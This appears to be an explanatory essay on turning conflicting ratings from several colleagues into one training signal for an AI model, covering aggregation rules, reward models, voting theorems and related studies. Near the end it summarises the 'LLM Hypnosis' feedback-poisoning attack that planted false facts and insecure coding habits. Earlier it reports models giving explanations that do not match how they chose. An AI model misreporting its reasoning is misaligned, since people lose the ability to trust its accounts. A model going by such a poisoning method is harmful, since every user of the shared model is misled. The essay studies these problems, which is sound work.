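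In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published a much larger experiment on this kind of influence, run on a social news site. They gave randomly chosen comments one fake upvote as soon as the comments appeared. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to upvote such a comment, and its final score was 25 percent higher on average. Those readers were mostly strangers, and the effect may differ among colleagues who know who clicked.

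Visible feedback has benefits too. Wang and colleagues made PaperPing's feedback public so that members could learn about and respect one another's preferences, and several participants said they had learned what interested their colleagues. If Ben objects privately and the assistant doubles the length of the note, Ana won't know why. If he objects publicly, she can also respond, and he may change his mind for good reasons.

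Private ratings are better for measuring what each person thinks, especially if the software chooses when to ask. Suppose it asks Ana, Ben and Cy to privately rate 20 randomly chosen posts each, and they rate them all. With the approval rates from the example, those 60 ratings would estimate the average about as precisely as the 130 voluntary reactions, and Cy's habit of speaking up only when annoyed wouldn't skew the estimate. But people may ignore the requests, and Wang and colleagues warn that frequent polls can disrupt a group. People can also deliberately exaggerate their private ratings.

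Surveying participants after a discussion interrupts them less than asking for feedback during it. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, a language model reads ten complete discussions at a time, along with participants' survey answers and explanations of any deadlock, and extracts lessons for a facilitator. This can show why a group got stuck, but a comment about the whole discussion still has to be matched to particular turns.

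After collecting private ratings, the software could show them to everyone, let people revise their own, and keep each person's original and revised ratings. To measure how much colleagues influence one another, it could do this for a random half of the posts and show reactions immediately for the rest. PaperPing used only visible reactions, so its deployment can't show how much private ratings would have differed.

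## How can conflicting feedback be combined into one training signal?

Suppose the assistant prepares two responses about the customer note. Response X sends every customer half a page now, with a link to Ben's full explanation. Response Y saves a plainer draft and waits until Cy has phoned the largest customer. The three colleagues privately rate both from 1 to 10. Ana gives X a 10, Ben a 9 and Cy a 1. All three give Y a 6.

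The software now has a separate rating $r_i$ from each participant $i$, but ordinary training needs a single score for each response, or at least a judgment of which response is better. An aggregation rule combines the ratings to produce one, and in this case the result depends on which rule is used.

| Aggregation rule | Score of a response $y$ | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | $\sum_i r_i(y)$ | 20 | 18 | X |
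| Majority choice | Number of participants who rate $y$ above the other response | 2 | 1 | X |
| Least-misery rule | $\min_i r_i(y)$ | 1 | 6 | Y |
| Nash product | $\prod_i r_i(y)$ | 90 | 216 | Y |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | $\sum_i w_i r_i(y)$ | 4.4 | 6 | Y |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | $\sum_i w_i r_i(y)$ | 8.8 | 6 | X |

In the last row, each person's weight is their share of the channel's messages. Ana wrote 60 percent of the messages and Cy wrote 10 percent. The row above it gives Cy most of the weight. If Ana and Ben split the remaining weight equally, Y wins when Cy's weight is above about 0.41.

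The additive rule lets Ana's and Ben's gains make up for Cy's loss, however large that loss is to Cy. Majority rule does not account for how strongly anyone feels. The least-misery rule depends only on the lowest rating, so a response rated 10, 10 and 5 would lose to Y. It also protects only people who submit ratings. If Cy never rates the responses, the lowest rating is 9 for X and 6 for Y, and X wins.

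The Nash product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, is a compromise that penalizes low ratings but still counts the high ones. The response rated 10, 10 and 5 would beat Y by 500 to 216. However, the result depends on where the scale starts. If the form had run from 0 to 9, Cy's lowest rating would be 0, so X would score 0.

### What an ordinary reward model does with the same people

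Ordinary preference training asks only which response each person prefers. Ana and Ben pick X and Cy picks Y. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these three labels best when it predicts a two-thirds chance of choosing X, so the reward model learns the gap

$$r(X) - r(Y) = \ln\frac{2/3}{1/3} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

Because the labels don't show how strongly each person prefers a response, the gap would be the same if Cy had rated X 5 instead of 1. It would also be the same if Cy's rating stayed at 1 but Ana and Ben barely preferred X and rated it 7 each, even though the ratings would then total 15 for X and 18 for Y.

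Now suppose Ana supplies eight labels, Ben four and Cy one, in the same proportions as their unequal reactions earlier. Twelve of the 13 labels favor X, and the gap grows to $\ln 12 \approx 2.48$ even though nobody has changed their opinion.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest gap into near certainty. For the training objective with the penalty $\beta$, the best possible policy satisfies

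$$\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi(Y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(X) - r(Y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If X and Y were equally likely before training and $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward gap of $\ln 2$ makes X 1,024 ($2^{10}$) times as likely as Y at the optimum. Real training usually stops short of the optimum but moves toward it. A two-to-one vote therefore doesn't lead the model to give Cy's preferred response a third of the time.

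### Pooled labels and the Borda count

The effect of pooling is less obvious with more than two responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity. It proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response.

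The reason is that, at the best fit, the number of comparisons the model predicts a response will win equals the number it actually won:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b).$$

A higher score $r(a)$ means more predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, and a model that can give each response any score. Real preference data meets these conditions only roughly.

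We can see the effect in the channel by adding two poor drafts, V and W. All three colleagues give V a 4 and W a 2, then compare every pair of drafts once.

| Response | Ana | Ben | Cy | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6 of 9 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 of 9 |
| V | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 of 9 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 9 |

The reward model now scores Y above X, although two of the three people still prefer X to Y and all three rank V and W below Y. Cy's strong dislike of X finally affects the result, but only because the set happens to include drafts that Cy ranks between X and Y.

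Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count tends to understate extreme preferences when most of a person's ratings are bunched in the middle. In their example, a college admissions chatbot has users who are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the low-income students. But the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

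Pooling does no harm when people's differences behave like random noise that is similar for every response, because the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average rating. Problems arise from systematic differences, such as Cy's objection to anything sent before the phone call. In general, no method can recover the average from comparisons alone, as the example with ratings of 7 shows.

As a partial remedy, the researchers trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some labels judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both preferred the harmful response for 25 percent of jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. When the researchers compared responses by the bottom of their ranges, one of the new models preferred the harmful response for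 13 percent. That model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

Scoring by the bottom of the range is a little like applying the least-misery rule to people whose names are missing. A team channel has the names, so a developer there could learn that Cy objected and what the objection was about.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It seems wrong that V and W should affect the choice between X and Y. A rule can avoid this, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that it must then give up something else. The theorem concerns rules that turn several people's rankings of at least three options into one group ranking. Four requirements seem reasonable:

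- The rule works for any set of individual rankings and never goes in circles. If the group puts X above Y and Y above V, it also puts X above V.
- If everybody prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. The Borda count fails the third, and majority voting on each pair fails the first because it can produce a cycle. For example, if Ana ranks the options X, Y, V, Ben ranks them Y, V, X, and Cy ranks them V, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to V, and V to X.

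The theorem doesn't imply that every rule is equally bad or that groups can't decide sensibly. It also doesn't apply to a choice between two responses, where a simple majority meets all the requirements, although an assistant can always write a third. Nor does it apply to the additive rule, which uses ratings instead of rankings, but adding ratings works only if Ana's 10 and Cy's 1 are on the same scale.

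### Training for the group that is worst off

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply an idea close to the least-misery rule during training itself. They divide raters into groups $u$, learn a reward $r_u$ for each group, and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The method groups raters by their choices, so no one has to label them in advance. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Then, at every step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the assistant to increase that group's reward.

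The paper proves its own impossibility theorem, unrelated to Arrow's. It shows that training on a single reward must leave a group worse off by at least some minimum amount, which increases as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. In a test that used GPT-4 in place of human raters, a single reward model predicted the choices of two equally large groups with 67 and 70 percent accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

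Chakraborty and colleagues then trained an open model with 7 billion parameters and measured how often each group would prefer it to the original. On one dataset, the model trained with their method won 57.5 percent of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60 percent by the second's. With a single reward and the ten-to-one split, the figures were 55 and 45 percent.

The method apparently learned from evenly divided raters, though, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on an even split, which had win rates of 56 and 52 percent. Across three datasets, the method beat that single reward by one to two points for one group and two to eight for the other, so balancing the data may bring much of the benefit. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

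The objective also differs from the least-misery rule because it uses each group's average reward over many responses. Suppose Ana rates one response 10 and the next one 2, while Cy rates them 2 and 10. Both average 6, so this pair scores higher than two responses that both people rate 5, even though one person is unhappy with each response. Taking turns may be fair for choosing restaurants, but if the company lost the customer over this note, a better response later would do little to make up for it to Cy.

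A more technical problem is that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in Cy's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it could make Ana the worst-off person in the formula. *MPO* (2025) also mentions that training can be unstable and that using several reward models takes a lot of computation.

### Predicting whether each member would agree

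The closest existing practice comes from research on political discussion, where people also have to share one text. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system at DeepMind that writes a consensus statement for a small group:

1. Four or five people each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits.
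2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads one person's opinion at a time and predicts how much that person would agree with each candidate.
4. A welfare function, which is an aggregation rule for numerical scores, combines the predictions and selects a statement.
5. The members rate the selected statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales, and these ratings help train the next version.

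The welfare functions all come from one formula. For $n$ people with predicted agreement $u_i$,

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ expresses how much the rule dislikes inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the ordinary average, which makes the same choices as the additive rule. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the $n$th root of the Nash product, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes the least-misery rule. Applied to the ratings of X and Y, the formula picks X only while $\alpha$ is below about 0.36, so even a mild dislike of inequality is enough to favor Y.

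The study involved 3,211 people in 746 groups and 2,922 questions. The main version, which selected statements by the average, beat ordinary prompted models in more than 70 percent of comparisons. It also beat the same fine-tuned model without the selection step, by a smaller but statistically significant margin. People preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member 65 percent of the time, although those members had written for themselves rather than for the group. Of the rounds in which the question initially divided the group, 41 percent ended with a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

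Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements reflected the particular people in the group by secretly leaving some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members' agreement with the resulting statements was about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, but they rated the statements' quality much the same. The system was therefore responding to individuals' opinions, not just writing statements that anybody would like.

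The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. Statements selected by the average, the Nash product and the minimum received about the same ratings by all three standards. In the one statistically significant comparison, the least satisfied member rated statements selected by the average higher than those selected by the minimum. The researchers suspect that selecting by the average already raises the lowest ratings. The reward model may also have contributed, because it learned from pairs of statements judged by the same person. Its training therefore did not put different people's scores on a common scale, which selecting by the minimum requires.

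### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's next system used a simulated election instead of adding up scores. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It predicts how each member would rank the candidates, then uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from those rankings. The method compares candidates two at a time and can pick a winner even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also prevents nearly identical candidates from splitting the vote.

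*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that the system uses a simulated vote and then a real one. It samples 16 statements, keeps the winner of the simulated election, and repeats this to get four finalists. The real members then rank the finalists, and the Schulze method picks a winner. Members write private critiques of the winner, the system produces revised statements, and the members vote again. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

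The experiments had 5,734 participants in the UK. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as the mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and the test left out the critique stage. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The paper's summary also lists perceived fairness among the advantages, but the detailed results show no difference in whether a statement fairly summarized the opinions or included the minority's view.

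People preferred the revised statements to the initial ones 64 to 68 percent of the time. The process also changed some opinions. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. It seemed to rise after statements by human mediators that people had preferred to the machine's, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

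Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to estimate how much the statements drew on minority opinions. The minority averaged 29 percent of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight rose because the system used critiques from people in the minority, not because a rule required it. In the channel, this would be like revising the note after Cy's complaint. Even so, people's opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

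*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the system, identifies the simulated election as the component most responsible for people's approval. Together with Bakker and colleagues' results, this suggests that selecting a response by each member's predicted preferences helps, but it doesn't suggest that one aggregation rule is better than another. Political statements may be an easy case because wording that pleases the average member often pleases the least satisfied one too. X and Y are harder because Cy dislikes what Ana wants.

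Critics have questioned what approval of a statement shows. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the tests can't distinguish a group that reasoned its way to common ground from one that received agreeable wording. The measured changes of opinion are some evidence that more than wording was involved, but they don't show that any member's reasons persuaded another. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objected in 2025 that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be steered toward consensus, and Palomo Hernández argued that the training target and the aggregation method already contain a view of what discussion is for. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes a voting rule that guarantees minorities enough influence to block the statements they like least.

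A team channel differs from these experiments. Everyone in an experiment wrote an opinion and ranked every finalist, so nobody was silent and it was clear what each judgment referred to. The members were equals, whereas Ana manages the project. They also didn't have to act on the statements they endorsed, while someone on the team has to either send the customer note or hold it back. A vague sentence that everyone can accept may be a success in a political discussion but useless to a customer whose software has failed.

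Bakker and colleagues used the combined score to choose among finished statements, rather than training the writing model to maximize it through reinforcement learning. Their work shows that predicted approval can guide a choice for a group, but it is only a partial answer to how to make a training signal.

### Can a model apply a rule itself?

A company might instead ask the assistant to apply a rule to what people have said. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested this on group recommendation, which means choosing something like a film or a restaurant for several people. They generated 1,000 groups of two, four or eight people with random ratings of five to 50 items, then explained one rule to a model and asked it for the winning item. In a tie, any of the winners counted as correct.

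The four models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 83 percent of the time, while Mistral was right 73 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were each right 56 percent of the time. Phi-4 was almost perfect up to 80 ratings, but all four models got worse from 100 ratings on. The models did best with the "most pleasure" rule, which picks the item with the highest single rating. They applied it correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the additive rule and 58 percent for the least-misery rule.

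Three solved examples in the prompt raised Phi-4's accuracy on the largest cases from 57 to 85 percent, while asking for an explanation hardly helped. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was right 53 percent of the time when the prompt grouped them by item, but 24 percent when it grouped them by person, as chat messages naturally do.

Today's leading models are much stronger than these four, and even Phi-4 could probably have handled six ratings from Ana, Ben and Cy. But a few lines of ordinary code can apply any of these rules without error, so it makes more sense to use the language model to work out what each person thinks of each draft and a program to do the arithmetic.

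A second study, *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025), is more relevant to how assistants behave by default because it didn't tell the models which rule to use. It gave four small models the ratings of 1,500 random groups of four and asked for the ten best items. The table shows how closely the models' lists matched those produced by three rules when there were 25 items. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

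| Model | Additive | Most pleasure | Least misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Phi-4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Random list | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Three of the models came closest to the additive rule, and Gemma 3 came closest to the most-pleasure rule. The least-misery rule was the worst match for every model, including with 50 and 75 items. The rules often agree, so a high match doesn't prove that a model was following that rule. Still, an assistant that behaved like these models would tend to choose X over Cy's objection, even though nobody had decided that it should.

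The models' explanations didn't reliably describe how they had made their choices. At least 94 percent of Phi-4's explanations described averaging the ratings. With 25 items, only 21 percent of Llama's did, and most just described the choices as popular, although Llama's lists matched the additive rule slightly better than Phi-4's.

### Can anyone compare Ana's 10 with Cy's 1?

The additive rule, the weighted sum and the least-misery rule all assume that a rating means the same thing whoever gives it. Bakker and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* calls it questionable and says it may reward people who exaggerate. Cy might give the same 1 out of mild annoyance or because Cy expects to lose the company's largest customer.

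A developer can correct for some rating habits by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings, which puts harsh and generous raters on the same scale. This needs many ratings per person. If each person has rated only X and Y, Ana's and Ben's ratings both become +1 for X and −1 for Y, and Cy's become −1 and +1. The adjustment then removes all information about how strong each preference is, so the additive rule becomes a majority vote.

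Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 has a similar weakness. With all four drafts included, X totals 2.00 points and Y totals 2.07, so the poor drafts V and W again affect the result.

Training a separate reward model for each person doesn't solve the problem either. If Ben picks X over Y nine times out of ten, his model learns a reward gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If Ana picks X six times out of ten, hers learns a gap of about 0.4. Ben's larger gap shows that he chooses more consistently, but he may not care more about the choice.

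The Nash product is less sensitive to the scale of each person's ratings. If Cy's ratings were all twice as high, both products would double and the choice would stay the same. But it needs a meaningful zero, such as the value of sending no note. Rankings avoid comparing the strength of preferences, but then Arrow's theorem applies and Cy can't express how much is at stake.

Tying the scale to consequences would be more practical. The form could define 1 as "this would do serious harm to my work" and 10 as "send it as it is". People could still interpret the words differently, but colleagues could at least ask Cy what the harm would be.

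### Should the weights change with the task?

Because authority can depend on the decision, a weight of 0.6 for Cy may suit the timing of the note but not its account of the failure. A fixed set of weights, like those in Muses-Bench, can't express this. A developer could instead use a separate set for each kind of decision $k$:

$$R_k(y) = \sum_i w_{i,k}\, r_i(y).$$

A group can also benefit from different rules at different times. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, trained a small model to predict how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find a restaurant recommendation. For each group, it compared the recommendations produced by six aggregation rules and selected the rule whose recommendation had the best predicted ratings. It selected the additive rule for six of the 16 test groups and a rule in which members take turns choosing for four.

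In a study with 284 people, the method's choices averaged 0.82 for fairness on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.61 for taking turns, 0.51 for the additive rule and 0.48 for least misery. The overall difference wasn't statistically significant, but in groups split into two camps, the method's choices seemed significantly fairer than the additive rule's. Taking turns scored slightly higher for satisfaction, at 0.70 compared with the method's 0.68.

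The participants were judging invented groups from outside, so the choice of restaurant did not affect them. The method adapts to the pattern of people's preferences, not to the subject of the decision, so it supports task-dependent weights only indirectly. None of the studies described here trained an assistant with such weights.

Responses X and Y also show a limit of aggregation rules, which can only choose among responses the assistant has already written. Each response combines two decisions, the wording of the note and its timing. X has the better note, and Y has the timing that Cy wants. If the software asked for separate ratings of the two, Cy's ratings might show no complaint about the text of X. The assistant could then write a third response that uses the note from X and holds it until after the phone call.

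Weights are easiest to vary between requests if the developer keeps the participants' scores separate and combines them only when choosing a response, as Bakker and colleagues did. A developer who has already used reinforcement learning to train the assistant on a combined score must train it again to change Cy's weight.

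## Who should set the weights, and can participants manipulate them?

The assistant holds the customer note if Cy gets 60 percent of the weight and sends it if Ana does. Someone therefore has to choose the weights, or an aggregation rule that implies them, before the ratings can determine what the assistant does.

The company that employs all three colleagues has the clearest claim to set the weights. It answers to the customer and already decides who may approve what, but its rules are usually coarse. An organization chart shows that Ana ranks above Ben, but not who decides how much to tell a customer about a fault. The channel's owner knows the work better, but if that is Ana, she would be setting the weight of her own opinion. The three colleagues could choose together, which would give each of them a reason to accept the result, but they would need a rule for that decision too. The developer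 knows nothing about the customer but has to ship some default, such as OpenAI's 2025 rule that the latest of several equally ranked instructions applies. If none of these parties sets the weights, they are left to the model.

### What models do when nobody has chosen

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested how often models make this choice without being asked. Each case had two users who rated the same five options. Du generated 1,000 cases with random ratings from 0 to 10 and built another 1,000 by pairing people who had rated the same films in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings.

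In 600 cases of each kind, the additive rule and the least-misery rule picked different options. In one case, the first user rated options A to E at 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rated them at 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The additive rule picked C, which has the highest total (10), and the least-misery rule picked D, which has the highest minimum (4).

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each answered three versions of every case, giving 18,000 responses in total. The first version only asked for a joint recommendation. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask when reasonable approaches led to different options. In the third, the user told the model to choose a reasonable approach and briefly explain it.

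When the request didn't say who should choose the rule, GPT recommended a single option in 93.3 percent of the conflict cases, Qwen in 96.1 percent and Claude in 97.9 percent. When the user delegated the choice, all three always recommended a single option. When the user kept the choice, GPT committed to an option once in 1,200 cases and the others never did. Instead, the models nearly always explained which option each rule led to and asked the user to pick a rule.

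The models still usually made a recommendation when both users had the same favorite, even though the user had kept control. GPT recommended the shared favorite every time, Claude in 98.5 percent of cases, and Qwen in 82.8 percent. The models differed more when the users had different favorites but both rules picked the same option. In those cases, Claude made a recommendation 65 percent of the time, Qwen 20 percent, and GPT 1 percent. GPT's caution is defensible because a third rule might have picked a different option.

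The next table shows the percentage of recommendations in the conflict cases that matched the additive rule's choice. Almost all the others matched the least-misery rule's choice.

| Model | Random ratings, choice left open | Random ratings, choice delegated | Film ratings, choice left open | Film ratings, choice delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
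| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

A team that switched from GPT to Claude could therefore get a different decision from the same ratings, even if nobody changed the policy. Individual models were also inconsistent. When Du reran 250 cases with an identical prompt, GPT changed its choice in 8 percent of them, Qwen in 10 percent and Claude in 20 percent. When the same ratings described restaurants, the figures were 15, 18 and 20 percent respectively, and for travel they were 15, 14 and 24 percent. Changing the subject seems to have affected GPT most, while Claude's choices varied about as much when the subject stayed the same.

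When Du named a rule, all three models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain these differences. But being able to apply a rule is no reason to let a model choose it. Election software can count the same ballots under several voting systems, but that doesn't mean it should pick the system. Anyone can check the count, whereas choosing between the two rules means deciding how large a loss to Cy is acceptable in exchange for Ana's and Ben's gains, and the ratings can't settle that.

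Du's cases are simpler than a team channel, with one request, two people and explicit numbers. One user writes the prompt for both people, so when that user lets the model choose, the other has not agreed to it. The cases don't address this problem, which groups would have. If Ana writes "you decide", she may be giving away a choice that is partly Cy's.

### Grounds for equal and unequal weights

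*Authority, Equality and Democracy* argues that an authority's legitimacy depends partly on fairness, which in politics requires an equal distribution of power. A company is not a democracy, and Ben and Cy accepted a manager when they took their jobs. Equal weights are still practical in the channel, because nobody has to judge whose opinion is worth more and everyone can check the sum.

Weighting participants by role gives more influence to those with more responsibility. If Ana is responsible for the release, it is reasonable to let her overrule the others about it. But a general weight of 0.6 for Ana would also train the assistant on her taste in sentence length and discount Ben's report that the draft gives the wrong cause.

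A third approach weights people by their stakes in a decision, meaning how much the options affect their interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power over a decision should be proportional to these stakes. On this view, equal votes are right in a general election because citizens' stakes are roughly equal, but not when a majority with little at stake can impose a large loss on a minority.

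*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) illustrates this with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who don't. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes are equal, but pass if votes are proportional to stakes, so each person gets their way on what matters most to them. One objection is that people with more property would gain more power. Angell and Huseby reply that other people's interests in the same decision also count, and that a large sum of money isn't necessarily a strong interest. In the channel, the value of Cy's largest account would likewise be only a rough guide to Cy's stake.

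However, honest, comparable ratings already include the stakes, so giving Cy's ratings extra weight for having more at stake counts the stakes twice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that a weighted majority vote avoids cycles if each person's weight, for each pair of options, is the difference that choice makes to them. If the ratings measure that difference, Ana gains 4 points from choosing X over Y, Ben gains 3, and Cy loses 5. With these weights, X wins by 7 to 5, the same two-point margin as its 20 to 18 win under the additive rule.

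The theorem also allows us to give extra priority to whoever would be worst off, by first applying a function to each rating that rises more slowly at the top of the scale. If the function is a logarithm, the differences become 0.51 for Ana, 0.41 for Ben and 1.79 for Cy, so Y wins, as it did under the Nash product.

Expertise is a good ground for unequal weights when a question has a right answer. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, considered a choice between two options that are equally likely to be right beforehand. If person $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and people judge independently, the group is right most often with weights

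$$w_i \propto \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}.$$

Suppose two members of a five-person group are right 90 percent of the time and the other three are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for one of the best members alone and 92.7 percent for a weighted vote. The weighted vote does better than a single best member because the weaker members break the tie when the two best disagree. If Ben is right about software faults 90 percent of the time and Ana and Cy 60 percent, the natural logarithms of their odds of being right give weights of 2.2, 0.41 and 0.41. Ben's view of the cause should then prevail even when both colleagues disagree with him.

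The formula doesn't help decide how long a note should be, because no length is correct for everyone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that knowledge gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests. When interests conflict, they want experts to influence a decision by persuading the others rather than by having extra votes.

The customer note therefore needs more than one set of weights. Ben's knowledge should count most for the cause, Cy's stake should count most for the timing, and equal weights are good enough for the style. The company seems best placed to set these weights in advance, with advice from the team, but the developer would have to provide the setting.

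### How one person can change the result

Under the additive rule, Cy can reverse the result by rating Y 10 instead of 6. Ana and Ben can respond in kind.

| Ratings | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 10 + 9 + 1 = 20 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | X |
| Cy exaggerates | 10 + 9 + 1 = 20 | 6 + 6 + 10 = 22 | Y |
| Ana exaggerates too | 10 + 9 + 1 = 20 | 1 + 6 + 10 = 17 | X |
| All three exaggerate | 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 | X |

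*Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) predicts this kind of escalation in elections that use ratings. Once voters see that exaggeration worked for others, everybody soon gives their favorite the highest rating and its rival the lowest. By the last row of the table, the additive rule has become a majority vote, and the ratings no longer show who cared most.

One exaggerated rating can matter in a large group too. In an example from *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018), 98 of 99 voters rate A one point above B on a scale from 0 to 100. The last voter gives A 0 and B 100, and B wins by two points on total score.

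Training on pairwise choices is no safer from manipulation. When the colleagues compared X, Y and the two poor drafts, V and W, Y won seven of its nine comparisons and X won six. If Ana falsely reports that she prefers both poor drafts to Y, Y drops to five wins and X comes first.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that such manipulation can affect more than one decision. A single ordinary user, with only prompts and up- or downvotes, could change a feedback-trained model for everybody. The attacker used the randomness in the model's answers to get the output they wanted, then upvoted it. Hillel and colleagues used this method to teach models invented facts, insecure coding habits and false financial news.

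### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no rule removes the problem entirely. The theorem covers rankings, ratings and any other procedure that meets three conditions:

- Chance plays no part.
- At least three outcomes are possible.
- No single participant can dictate the result.

Under any such procedure, a participant with certain preferences has no strategy that is best whatever the others do, and so has to guess how they will vote.

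The theorem doesn't apply to two drafts. In a majority vote between X and Y, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Under the additive rule, everyone always does best by rating their favorite 10 and the other 1, even if those aren't their honest ratings. With a third draft, participants have to guess which two drafts are in close contention. Suppose Cy likes a new draft Z best, Y second and X least. Cy should rate Y 10 if the close contest is between X and Y, and 1 if it is between Y and Z.

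Gibbard showed in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) that adding chance helps only a little. The only procedures that still give everyone a best strategy are lotteries over rules that either let only one person influence the outcome or allow only two outcomes. The channel could draw a name each time and follow that person's wishes. No one would gain by misstating their wishes, but the other two people would be ignored each time.

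In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) extended these results to preference training. They proved that existing methods for raters who disagree, including MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. With one of these methods, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost worthless to the group. However, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit, which for three colleagues is a third.

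Using the median rating instead of the average partly protects against manipulation. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a rater whose honest rating of a response is 3 and who expects two others to rate it 6. Reporting 0 lowers the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. In the channel, the median is 9 for X and 6 for Y, and Y's median stays at 6 if Cy rates Y 10.

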